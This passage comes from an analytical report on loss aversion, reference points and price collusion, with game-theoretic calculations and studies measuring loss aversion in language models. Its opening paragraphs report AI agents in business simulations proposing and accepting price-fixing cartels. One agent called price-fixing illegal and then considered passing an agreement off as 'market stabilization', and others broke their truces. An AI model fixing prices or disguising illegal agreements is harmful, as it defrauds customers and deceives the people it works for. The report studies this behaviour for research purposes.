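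Andon Labs then had Fable 5 compete with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In five runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Andon Labs counted cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. The number of emails doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

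The agents colluded despite recognising the legal problem. Early in one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Elsewhere in its notes, it mentioned that the customers were only simulated, so it might behave differently in a real shop. But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, which suggests that it didn't treat everything as a game.

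Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena despite colluding. Its agreements may not have raised its profits, or it may have run the rest of the business badly.

Many of the agreements models make in these simulations are short-lived. In a later test, the models Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

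An agreement does not change the temptation to cheat. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day from the cheapest seller. At $2.15, the three sellers share the sales and each earns $6.50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 earns $19.20 a day until the others respond. If they responded by selling at cost forever, any seller with a δ of at least 0.66 would do better to keep the agreement, and a business that plans for a year has a much higher δ than that. Sol may have expected a milder response, expected the others to cheat first, or thought little about the following days.

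## How would reference points and loss aversion change the outcome?

Subtracting a fixed sum from every profit makes no difference to an agent that cares only about profit, but it can affect a loss-averse agent by turning a modest gain into a loss. Economists model such an agent by adding a reference point r to its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, use a common form of this utility. For a firm with profit π, it is:

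u = π + η × (π − r), if π is at least r
u = π − ηλ × (r − π), if π is below r

Here η sets how much gains and losses matter compared with the profit itself, and λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A typical estimate of λ for people is 2.25. With that value, η = 1 and a reference point r of 30, a profit of 34 is worth 34 + 4 = 38, and a profit of 26 is worth 26 − 9 = 17.

Reference points and loss aversion don't change the most profitable price within a single period, because a higher profit still means a higher utility. The competitive price in the test market is therefore still 1.47. Loss aversion matters when an agent weighs one period against another, or a safe outcome against a risky one.

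### Easier to keep, harder to begin

As before, a firm in the test market earns 33.75 while both hold the monopoly price, 41.17 when it cuts its price and 22.29 once both compete, so δ* is 0.39 without loss aversion. Now suppose that the firm has come to see 33.75 as normal, so that r = 33.75. Its utilities are then:

- 33.75 for holding the price;
- 41.17 + 7.42 = 48.59 for the cut;
- 22.29 − 2.25 × 11.46 = −3.50 for each period of punishment.

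The threshold becomes (48.59 − 33.75) ÷ (48.59 + 3.50) = 0.28. The cut looks more tempting than before, but the punishment looks worse by a larger factor.

If r is the competitive profit of 22.29, none of these outcomes is a loss. All the differences double, so δ* stays at 0.39 however loss-averse the firm is.

If r is last period's profit, the firm gets used to whatever it earns. After a cut it is used to 41.17, so earning 22.29 in the first period of punishment feels like a loss of 18.88. From the next period on, 22.29 feels normal. With this reference point, δ* falls to 0.26.

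But loss aversion can make collusion harder to start. Suppose both firms charge 1.47 and earn 22.29 each, and one raises its price to 1.92 alone. It earns 11.80 for one period, then its rival follows and both earn 33.75. A firm that cares only about profit finds this worthwhile if δ is at least (22.29 − 11.80) ÷ (33.75 − 11.80) = 0.48. If the reference point r is the competitive profit, the initial loss of 10.49 counts 3.25 times and the later gains of 11.46 count twice, so the threshold rises to 34.1 ÷ (34.1 + 22.9) = 0.60.

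| Reference point | δ needed to keep the monopoly price | δ needed to raise the price first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Competitive profit | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Last period's profit | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Collusive profit | 0.28 | 0.48 |

If λ were 1, every row would match the first, so the differences come from loss aversion alone. In these cases, loss aversion never makes collusion harder to keep or easier to begin, but whether it affects each of these depends on r. A firm that already regards the collusive profit as normal sees both the competitive profit and the temporary sacrifice as losses, so making the first move toward collusion is no harder for it than for an ordinary firm.

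The figure of 0.26 depends on a doubtful assumption, which implies that a firm passes up a windfall partly for fear of getting used to it. Turner (2025), in *Cartel Formation under Manager Loss Aversion*, considers this unrealistic and assumes instead that a manager who knows the high profit will last one period doesn't adjust to it. With that change, δ* in the third row is 0.34, so more than half of the effect disappears.

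At the δ of 0.95 that most experiments use, agents are patient enough to sustain collusion in every row of the table. Loss aversion would then mainly affect whether a firm is willing to raise its price first. For a firm with r at the competitive profit, going first would be worthwhile if it had to wait no more than 10 periods for its rival to follow, compared with 14 for a firm that isn't loss-averse. In the two-price version of the market, the minimum chance of facing a cooperative rival that makes collusion worth trying rises from 5% to 7%. These changes are small, and language-model agents that start with high prices don't need to make the first move.

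### When the last period is known

In theory, collusion unravels backwards from the last period if the players know when that period is. Shalev (1998), in *Loss Aversion in Repeated Games*, showed that loss aversion can prevent this. The players compare each payoff with the previous one, and only decreases count as extra losses. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

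Suppose both players cooperate until the last round, whatever the other does, and then defect. Their payoff drops once, from 4 to 1. A player who defected earlier would get 5 for a while but would then drop by 4 instead of 3. If a player dislikes drops enough, it is better off not getting used to 5, even though the other player never retaliates.

Over ten rounds, this requires an extreme dislike of drops. A player could gain up to 9 points by defecting from the start, so they must weigh the one extra point of decline at least nine times as heavily as a point of payoff. If the players also punish defection by defecting for the rest of the game, defection is tempting only in the second-to-last round, and a weight of 1 is enough.

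The test market gives a similar result when r is last period's profit. Cutting the price one period before the end raises profit by 7.42, which counts twice. It also makes the final drop in profit 7.42 larger, which counts 2.25 times but comes one period later. With grim trigger, the firms can therefore keep the price at 1.92 until the second-to-last period if δ is at least 2 ÷ 2.25 = 0.89. Turner's objection applies fully here, because the result disappears if the firm doesn't get used to the extra profit.

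Shalev points out that always defecting is also an equilibrium, so loss aversion makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in the last round of Affonso's dilemmas looks like Shalev's cooperative equilibrium, but a model that doesn't reason backwards from the end would behave in much the same way.

### How collusion grows, and what a shock does to it

If reference points adjust to past payoffs, collusion can reinforce itself. *Gradual Development and Rough Transition of Cooperation with Reference Dependence* (Onoda, 2023) models each player's reference point as a weighted average of its previous reference point and its latest payoff. When players begin to cooperate, they earn more than they are used to, and their reference points rise. Returning to competition would then be a larger loss, so they can sustain more cooperation in the next period.

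Suppose two firms in the test market have a δ of 0.30 and judge the future by their current reference point. While that reference point is the competitive profit, the highest price they can sustain is about 1.84, which earns each of them 33.2. Once 33.2 becomes their reference point, the minimum δ needed to sustain the monopoly price falls from 0.39 to 0.29, so they can raise their price to the monopoly level of 1.92.

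Raising the reference point above the collusive profit makes collusion harder to sustain. If firms are used to earning more than the collusive profit, holding the price is a loss, and a firm can reduce that loss by cheating. In the test market, δ* is lowest when r equals the collusive profit and rises back to 0.39 as r approaches 41.17.

Onoda uses this to explain what happens when conditions worsen. In a simulated market with 15 colluding firms, a sixteenth firm enters and lowers the profit that collusion can sustain. The firms, still used to the old profit, are tempted to cheat to recover it. Profits fall below their new long-run level and recover only as the firms adjust. When a firm leaves instead, profits rise smoothly.

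Turner reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that bad news helps cartels form. In this model, managers who have been competing take their old competitive profit as the reference point. When demand falls, competing earns them less than that, which feels like a loss. Collusion can help them avoid the loss, and a return to competition becomes a harsher punishment for cheating.

For two firms that choose quantities, have no costs and face a straight-line demand curve, Turner derives

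δ* = 9 ÷ [17 + 64 × l × (A₁²/A₂² − 1)],

where A₁ and A₂ are the prices at which nobody would buy, before and after the fall in demand, and l is the extra weight on losses. Without loss aversion δ* is 0.53 before and after. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains (l = 1.25), a 5% drop in A lowers δ* to 0.35. The effect weakens if A drops by more than about 6%, since even the monopoly profit is then below what managers were used to.

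The two models' results conflict less than they appear to, because the models start from different reference points. A bad shock stabilises collusion if colluding still earns firms more than they are used to, but otherwise it encourages cheating.

Cartel records give Turner's version some support. Of 92 European Commission decisions published between 1998 and 2024, Turner found 47 that named a cause for the cartel. Worsening conditions, such as higher costs or a new competitor, appeared in 27 of these, and improving conditions in 5. But firms often claim to have been in crisis in the hope of a smaller fine, and falling profits could lead to cartels for reasons other than loss aversion.

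A bonus for reaching a target, or the threat of dismissal for missing it, gives the managers in this model the same kind of utility even if they feel nothing about losses. Spagnolo had already shown more generally, in *Managerial Incentives and Collusive Behaviour*, that managers who prefer smooth profits can sustain collusion at a lower δ. With capped bonuses, they can sustain it at any δ, because a manager whose bonus stops growing at the collusive profit gains nothing from a price cut, however impatient that manager is.

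Buyers may also have reference points, which restrain prices. In Manganelli (2017), *Cartel pricing dynamics with reference-dependent preferences*, buyers dislike paying more than they expected, so a cartel has to raise its price gradually, as their expectations rise.

### What experiments with people show

In theory, loss aversion can affect cooperation only when some outcomes lie above the reference point and others below it, so having losses at stake is not enough. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all the differences between outcomes and drops out, as it does when every outcome is a gain. *Effects of individual decision theory assumptions on predictions of cooperation* (1998) likewise concludes that, in social dilemmas generally, conditions for cooperation are best when outcomes include both gains and losses, and that they improve as loss aversion increases.

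Few experiments test this mixed case. In *The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas*, van Assen and Snijders (2010) derived the same prediction for games with no fixed end. They then measured participants' attitudes to risk and loss, had them play several such games, and found that risk aversion promoted cooperation and that loss aversion "possibly" did.

Hauk (1999) found a clearer pattern in games of fixed length. When mutual defection paid a negative amount, participants cooperated to avoid losses. When it paid a positive amount, the same wish to avoid losses kept them defecting. If the reference point is zero, these results fit the calculations for the test market, where loss aversion encourages agents to leave a competitive outcome that feels like a loss, but otherwise discourages them from taking the first step away from it.

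The more common experiment pays participants a sum at the start and makes every outcome a deduction from it. The results conflict:

| Experiment | Game | Cooperation when outcomes are losses |
|---|---|---|
| Suchon | Prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end | Higher |
| Ispano and Schwardmann | Traveller's dilemma | Higher at first, then no difference |
| Sun and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, three studies | Lower |

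In *The emergence of cooperation in the loss domain* (Suchon, 2025), participants who faced losses tried cooperation more often, but they also punished defection more strongly and were slower to forgive. *Differences in cooperation between social dilemmas of gain and loss* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2021) found that people facing losses were more selfish and more often expected their partner to defect, and that the effect did not depend on how loss-averse each participant was. A brain-imaging experiment, *Neural basis of cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma in a loss context*, also found less cooperation over losses.

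In *Cooperating over losses and competing over gains*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2017) looked for the cause using the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount between €3 and €8. Both receive the lower amount, but the player who named it gets €3 extra and the other pays €3. Each therefore wants to slightly undercut the other, like two sellers of similar products. In the loss version, players received €11 in cash and named an amount to give back.

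By the fifth round of the first experiment, the average claim was €3.51 in the gain version and €4.96 in the loss version, after allowing for the €11. In a second experiment with ten rounds, the difference had disappeared by the end. Players facing losses took more risks and made more mistakes, scoring 4.2 out of 8 in a quiz about the game, compared with 5.9 for players facing gains. They were no more generous. Ispano and Schwardmann therefore don't attribute the effect to loss aversion, which their design couldn't test. In an extra version where players could win or lose money, most chose the claim that minimised the risk of a loss.

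A reference point can also affect play without any extra weight on losses. Schneider and Leland (2015), in *Reference dependence, cooperation, and coordination in games*, suggest that players judge outcomes against the payoff they can guarantee themselves, and cooperate if the gain from joint cooperation exceeds the loss from cooperating alone. In an earlier experiment that they cite, 17% of people cooperated in a dilemma where the loss was larger and 58% in one where the gain was larger. In the two-price test market, the gain is 11.46 and the loss 10.49, so the rule narrowly favours the high price, even if the firms meet only once. Giving losses 10% more weight would make it favour the low price.

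### Programs that learn with a reference point

A program can use a reference point without predicting anything. In aspiration learning, it keeps its price if its last profit reached a target and otherwise tries another price. Suppose two such programs can charge only 1.92 or 1.47, and both have a profit target of 30.

1. Both charge 1.92, earn 33.7 and stay there.
2. One charges 1.47 by accident and earns 36.8, so it keeps the low price. The other earns 11.8 and switches to 1.47.
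3. Both now earn 22.3, which is below the target, so both switch back to 1.92.

A forced-deviation test would show a price cut, a brief punishment and a return to high prices, although neither program predicts the other's behavior. With a target of 20, two programs that start at a price of 1.47 never leave it. With a target of 35, they don't settle at 1.92 either, because the 33.7 they get there is below the target. As in Onoda's model, an aspiration can support collusion if collusion satisfies it, and can undermine collusion otherwise.

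Giving a Q-learning program human-like loss aversion has had less effect. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated learners that applied loss aversion of λ = 2.25 and other features of prospect theory, such as overweighting small probabilities, when choosing their moves. The reference point was based on the learner's own past payoffs, its expected payoffs or its opponent's payoffs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs with a memory of the last two rounds ended in mutual defection.

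Pairs of ordinary learners also defected, so there was no cooperation for loss aversion to strengthen or destroy. Among learners with memory, the only exception was a pair of loss-averse learners whose reference points followed their own past payoffs. The theory gives reason to expect an effect there, but Waldner and colleagues treat it as an unexplained anomaly. Their result doesn't carry over directly to pricing, where Q-learning programs reach high prices.

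An agent that compares its profit with its rival's has another reason to compete. In the test market, cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66 raises its own profit to 41.2 and lowers its rival's to 20.1. Raising its price first also looks worse, because the agent earns 11.8 while its rival earns 36.8. The profit an agent uses for comparison can therefore matter more than the weight it gives to losses.

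### Bargainers and bidders

Loss aversion can prevent a good deal. Suppose the snowboard's owner, who values it at $40, and the colleague, who values it at $90, both take what they now own as the reference point and count the board and the money separately. For the owner, giving up the board costs 40 + 2.25 × 40 = 130, while each dollar received counts as 2, so the lowest acceptable price is $65. The colleague values getting the board at 180 and counts each dollar paid as 3.25, so the highest acceptable price is about $55, and they don't trade. Agents that count only the net gain from the whole deal could still trade.

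Even then, loss aversion can weaken a bargainer. Suppose the owner has an offer that leaves a gain of $20, and could hold out for $30 with a 75% chance of success and a 25% chance of no deal. Holding out brings $22.50 on average. But if the $20 has become the owner's reference point, holding out is worth only 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 45 = 18.75, which is less than 20, so the owner accepts. A buyer's agent can exploit this by making an early offer and threatening to walk away.

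A bargainer who expected more than the current offer may do the reverse. Prospect theory also assumes that each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before, which makes people gamble to get back to the reference point. An owner who had counted on $30 may then hold out even when doing so yields less than $20 on average. Ispano and Schwardmann measured a greater appetite for risk over losses, which is consistent with this prediction.

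In a first-price auction, loss aversion tends to raise bids. Suppose a bidder values an ad slot at $1 and thinks its rival is equally likely to bid any amount from $0 to $1. The most profitable bid is $0.50, which earns $0.25 on average. If the bidder uses that $0.25 as its reference point, it counts losing the auction as a loss, and its best bid rises to about $0.58. It gives up some average profit to win more often, and the seller benefits.

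A fixed reference point doesn't change the best bid in a second-price auction, which is still the bidder's full value. A reference point that depends on the bidder's own expectations can make a different bid better. Meisner and von Wangenheim show this kind of effect in school admissions, where applicants who aren't loss-averse do best by listing schools in their true order of preference. A loss-averse applicant with little chance at a popular school may not rank it first, even if it is their favorite, because hoping to get in would make rejection hurt more.

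The same formula applies to a bidder that either wins a fixed profit or gets nothing. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, the bidder would prefer no chance of winning to a chance below 20%. Loss aversion may therefore make a likely winner bid more and keep an unlikely winner from bidding, which would reduce competition without collusion.

Loss aversion is also a problem for bidders who collude by taking turns. If two of them alternate between a profit of 95 cents and nothing, and each compares every auction with the one before, each winning round is worth 1.90 and each losing round −2.14. On average, this is worse than never winning. If an agent instead added up its results over several auctions, its income would be steady.

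Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, found in simulations that the period over which rewards are compared mattered. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly chose between a large and a small reward, and got nothing if both chose the same one. The researchers reduced a program's reward whenever its total over the last two rounds was below the other's. Programs that alternate have equal two-round totals, so they avoid this penalty, but comparing single rounds would have penalised one of them every time. The programs learned to take turns much sooner with the penalty. In the simpler version of the game without it, reliable turn-taking required programs that weighted future rewards very heavily, and it took them more than 100,000 rounds, compared with about 25 for people.

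## Are language models loss averse?

Economists usually measure loss aversion with gambles. A coin toss decides whether a participant wins an amount G or loses an amount L, and anyone who declines the gamble neither wins nor loses anything. A participant who weighs gains and losses equally accepts whenever G is larger than L. One who weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains accepts only if G is larger than λ × L, so λ equals G ÷ L when they are indifferent between accepting and declining.

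### Reading λ from choices

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, used six gambles in which the gain was always $6 and the loss rose from $2 to $7. If an agent accepts the gamble with a $4 loss and rejects the one with a $5 loss, its point of indifference is between those two losses, so λ is between 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 and 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Yechiam and Tarabeih take the average, 1.35.

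The method is coarse, so a λ slightly above or below 1 may show only how an agent breaks ties. An agent with no loss aversion accepts the gamble with a possible loss of $5 and is indifferent to the one with a possible loss of $6. The calculation gives it a λ of 1.10 if it rejects the $6 gamble and 0.93 if it accepts.

Agents also don't always give the same answer to the same question. Researchers therefore often fit a formula for the probability of accepting a gamble:

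P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μV))

Here V is how much better the gamble is than the alternative, given λ, and μ measures how consistently the agent picks the better option. At μ = 0 it chooses at random. Some experiments can't separate λ from μ:

- If all outcomes are losses, λ multiplies everything. Take a choice between losing $4 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $10. The options are worth −4λ and −5λ, so V is −λ and only the product μλ affects the choice. An agent with λ = 2 and μ = 1 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and μ = 2.
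- If the formula has no μ, randomness can look like loss aversion. An agent that answers at random accepts half the time when it could win $10 or lose $5. Without μ, the formula fits this only if the gamble is worth nothing to the agent, which means λ = 2. If the agent could win $5 or lose $10, the same random answers would give λ = 0.5.
- If the agent is perfectly consistent, its choices only set limits on λ. An agent that accepts every favourable gamble and rejects all others could have any λ from 1 up to the smallest ratio G ÷ L that it accepted.

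*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4, when every outcome was a loss. This difference in risk-taking can't show which model is more loss averse. Gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss can, and the experiment also included 30 of those.

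### The human benchmark is disputed

The best-known estimate of loss aversion in people is 2.25, from a 1992 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. According to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), that estimate came from a single study of 25 graduate students at an elite American university. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

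Other researchers think much of this comes from how experimenters choose their gambles. In the list of six above, most of the losses are smaller than the gain. A participant who pays little attention and switches from accepting to rejecting halfway down the list gets a λ of 1.35 without being loss averse. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite a re-analysis of the same data by Yechiam and Zeif, which found a λ of only 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for gambles with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order. An earlier analysis of 17 studies by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart had found a λ of 1.31.

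Yechiam is a party to this dispute, but new experiments had similar results. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes five studies by Zeif and Yechiam with 2,001 participants. The studies found no loss aversion for small amounts when gains and losses were presented symmetrically and in random order, but did find it when they used the design of the original study. A language model with a λ of 1.1 is therefore much less loss averse than people by one benchmark and about as loss averse by another.

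### Nine models, and gains that feel bigger than losses

The most thorough test of current models is by Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked nine models to choose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs, and a third of the choices set a possible gain against a possible loss. Every choice came in a fresh prompt.

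Their formula values a gain of x at x^α and a loss of x at −λx^β. If α or β is below 1, each extra pound matters less than the one before, so λ no longer exactly equals G ÷ L. Kimi K2.5 has a λ of 1.046, an α of 0.387 and a β of 0.383. The gain G that makes up for an even chance of losing £10 solves G^0.387 = 1.046 × 10^0.383, which gives about £11. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each model.

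| Model | λ | Gain needed to risk losing £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £10.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £10.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £10.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £11.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £11.20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £10.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £11.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £4.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | – |

By the same calculation, a person with Tversky and Kahneman's values would need about £25. Seven of the nine models need between £10 and £11.20. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest λ, but no formula based on money described its choices well, so its λ means little. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worse than the certain amount.

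Most of the models followed expected value, the average result of a gamble. Five of the nine (all but Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini and the two Llama models) accepted at least 94% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the certain amount and at most 10% of those with a lower one. When the two were equal, most models tended to choose the certain amount. That tendency alone can push λ slightly above 1.

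The estimate of λ also depends on what the prompt includes. Kimi K2.5's λ, estimated from all its choices, was 1.07 when each choice had its own prompt, 1.18 when the prompt also included the model's earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the choices came in one list. GPT-5 nano's λ stayed between 1.00 and 1.04. Most gains in the mixed gambles were larger than the losses, so Kimi's rise might be the same list effect that critics see in experiments with people. A pricing agent's prompt normally includes its own history, so the middle condition is closest to its situation.

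Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion, when they rated outcomes one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains about four times as intensely as small losses. The gap mostly disappeared when the model rated all the outcomes together. It also did not show up in choices, so what a model writes about losses is a poor guide to how it acts on them.

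### Why other tests disagree

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) got much more scattered results. They used lists of lotteries from an experiment in which people had an average λ of 2.63, and asked each question many times.

| Model | λ | Does the formula fit the choices? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | Yes |
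| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | No |

Wang and colleagues describe the two values of 0.01 as boundary values that reflect irregular choices rather than stable preferences. GPT-5 mini's 4.00 may be a boundary value too. Their formula has no μ, so some of the spread could come from differences in how randomly the models answer.

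They also told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step but not to calculate expected values. Marks and Vollberg gave no such instruction, and most of their models behaved as if they had done the calculation. The ban could explain these two models' high λs, although nobody has run the same models with and without it. Firms tell pricing agents to maximise profit and have no reason to forbid the calculation, so the estimates near 1 are probably the better guide to how those agents behave.

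In a real market, however, a seller doesn't know the exact probability that its rival will retaliate. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their lotteries with phrases such as "highly likely", the models chose less consistently and the estimates changed. A λ measured with exact odds may not carry over to a market where an agent has to guess them.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a λ of 1.54 for a Qwen model, but also found that the model's value function curved differently for gains and losses. With those curves, and ignoring a small distortion of probabilities, the model would accept a risk of losing 1 for a gain of about 1.50, a risk of losing 10 for 11.30, and a risk of losing 100 for 86. It would therefore be loss averse at the two smaller stakes but not at the largest, where the required gain is less than the possible loss.

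### What fear does

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, on even gambles. In its normal state, the model showed little sign of loss aversion. They then tried two ways of inducing fear, which makes people avoid risks and in some experiments raises their λ.

When prompted to act afraid, the model rejected every gamble. Its λ could then be any number above the highest ratio of gain to loss on offer, so the experiment can't measure it. The researchers also added a pattern associated with fear directly to the model's internal activations, which had a milder effect. The model still responded to the size of the gain and the loss, but it accepted gambles with a possible loss only if they offered an extra fixed amount, which the researchers call an entry fee.

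An agent that wants a fixed extra amount to take any gamble can look loss averse when it isn't. Suppose an agent with a λ of 1 wants an extra $5. It needs a possible gain of $15 to risk losing $10, which looks like a λ of 1.5, but a possible gain of $105 to risk losing $100, which looks like a λ of 1.05. An experiment has to vary the stakes to tell this fixed amount from loss aversion.

Tak and colleagues also tested for the endowment effect, the tendency of people to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Many economists explain it by loss aversion, and in the snowboard example from the last section it prevented a good trade. Qwen3 showed the reverse, naming lower prices as a seller than as a buyer. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that training a model to be helpful may make it favour fair prices over its own interest. A negotiating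 agent like this would make deals easily but might sell too cheaply.

### Describing an auction as a risk of loss

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether talk of losses changes behaviour in a market. Three bidders, who each valued the item at between $0 and $49, took part in second-price auctions, where the best bid is the item's full value to the bidder. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, older models that Zhu and colleagues picked because they still make mistakes. On average, the models bid $2.67 too little.

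| What the researchers changed | Average bid minus value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −$2.67 |
| Described outcomes as gains | −$2.51 |
| Described outcomes as losses from a starting sum | −$3.44 |
| Described the payment as a deduction from a starting sum | −$3.40 |
| Told the model to be risk averse | −$4.71 |
| Explained that a bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | −$1.53 |
| Laid out what happens after winning and after losing | −$1.13 |
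| Raised the price step by step and asked who stays in | about −$0.50 |

Describing outcomes as losses made underbidding worse. Zhu and colleagues say a simple theory of loss aversion predicts the opposite, presumably because a bidder who fears losing the auction should bid more. But a bidder who sees the payment as the loss might bid less, so the result doesn't clearly count for or against loss aversion. The prompt also included the instruction "Think carefully about what you might lose", which may have made the models cautious in general. The effect may not be robust. For the similar prompt about deductions, the change in the size of bidding errors was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they tested.

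Explaining the rules changed bids more, and in the right direction. The models' most common plan was to bid just under their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in this one. So the main problem was a misunderstanding of the rules. Newer models already bid close to their value, which leaves less for any of these prompts to change.

The models' written plans again gave little indication of what had changed their bids. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but had no detectable effect on bids overall. The sentence explaining that a bid doesn't set the payment reduced errors, but none of the 600 plans mentioned this.

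### Is avoiding a price war loss aversion?

Neither these studies nor the pricing experiments by Fish, Keppo, Lee and their colleagues measured λ in a repeated pricing game. The closest evidence is that GPT-4 agents sometimes wrote about avoiding price wars, and that planting such sentences in their notes raised their prices slightly. This may not reflect loss aversion, because an agent without it also has good reason to avoid a price war.

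In the test market, at the usual δ of 0.95, holding the monopoly price forever is worth 33.75 ÷ 0.05 = 675. Cutting the price and then competing forever is worth 41.17 + 0.95 × 22.29 ÷ 0.05 = 465. An agent that cares only about total profit would therefore hold the price, because starting a price war would lose it 210. A loss-averse agent would also hold the price, so we can't infer anything about λ from that choice.

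If the models' behaviour in gambles carried over to pricing, loss aversion would hardly matter. Suppose a firm has come to see the monopoly profit as normal and weighs losses 1.1 times as heavily as gains, which is typical of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested. The lowest δ at which it holds the monopoly price falls from 0.39 to 0.37. With the human average of 1.96 it would fall to 0.25. (The formula in the last section also counts profit itself, so its λ of 2.25 corresponds to a ratio of only 3.25 ÷ 2 = 1.63 in a gamble.)

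A fixed fee could distinguish between the two explanations, because it shouldn't change the behavior of an agent that only wants more profit. For an agent that treats zero profit as its reference point, the right fee turns a price war from a smaller gain into a loss. The table shows the critical discount factor δ* for different fees and values of λ, where λ is measured as in a gamble.

| Fee per period | Profit if the firm holds, cuts, or is in a price war | δ*, λ = 1 | δ*, λ = 1.1 | δ*, λ = 2.25 |
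|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.75, 41.17, 22.29 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 28 | 5.75, 13.17, −5.71 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 45 | −11.25, −3.83, −22.71 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The experiment could run as follows:

1. The rival is a program that plays grim trigger, and the agent knows this. Duffy and colleagues did the same with people. It rules out the possibility that the agent avoids a price cut because it expects more retaliation than it would really get.
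2. Both firms start at 1.92. The agent can hold that price or cut to 1.66, and it knows the chance that the market continues after each period, which serves as δ.
3. The researchers repeat the choice many times in fresh prompts, for each fee and for values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7, and find the δ at which the agent cuts its price half the time.

An agent that only cares about future profit would switch at the same δ whatever the fee. A loss-averse agent would switch at a lower δ when the fee is 28 but not when it is 45, because at 45 every outcome is a loss and λ cancels out. An agent that just becomes more cautious when it sees negative numbers should also behave differently at 45. Using the δ at which the agent cuts half the time also helps, because that δ doesn't depend on how randomly the agent chooses, as long as it responds to δ at all.

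The result gives λ directly. With the fee of 28,

λ = (7.42 ÷ δ − 13.17) ÷ 5.71,

so an agent that switches at a δ of 0.33 has a λ of 1.63.

The prompt would have to say that the firm can't go bankrupt, because otherwise even an agent without loss aversion would have a practical reason to avoid negative profits. The agent may also compare its profit with what it is used to earning instead of with zero, in which case the fee would have no effect once the agent was used to it. To check for this, the researchers could drop the fee and first give the agent a record of earning either 33.75 or 22.29 per period in a separate market. An agent with a λ of 2.25 that compared its profits with its past earnings would switch at a δ of 0.22 after the high profits and 0.39 after the low ones.

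Such an experiment could detect loss aversion as strong as the traditional estimates for people. But with the fee of 28, a λ of 1.1 moves the switching point by only about 0.01, a shift that would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

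## Where do the reference points of a trained system come from?

People usually take their reference points from experience, such as last year's profit or the price they paid. An AI agent can acquire one from the human text it first learns from, later training, the rewards in reinforcement learning, figures in its prompt, or targets that its owner sets. The source matters because it determines who can change the reference point. A firm can delete a figure from a prompt much more easily than it can undo what a model learned from text.

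### Human text

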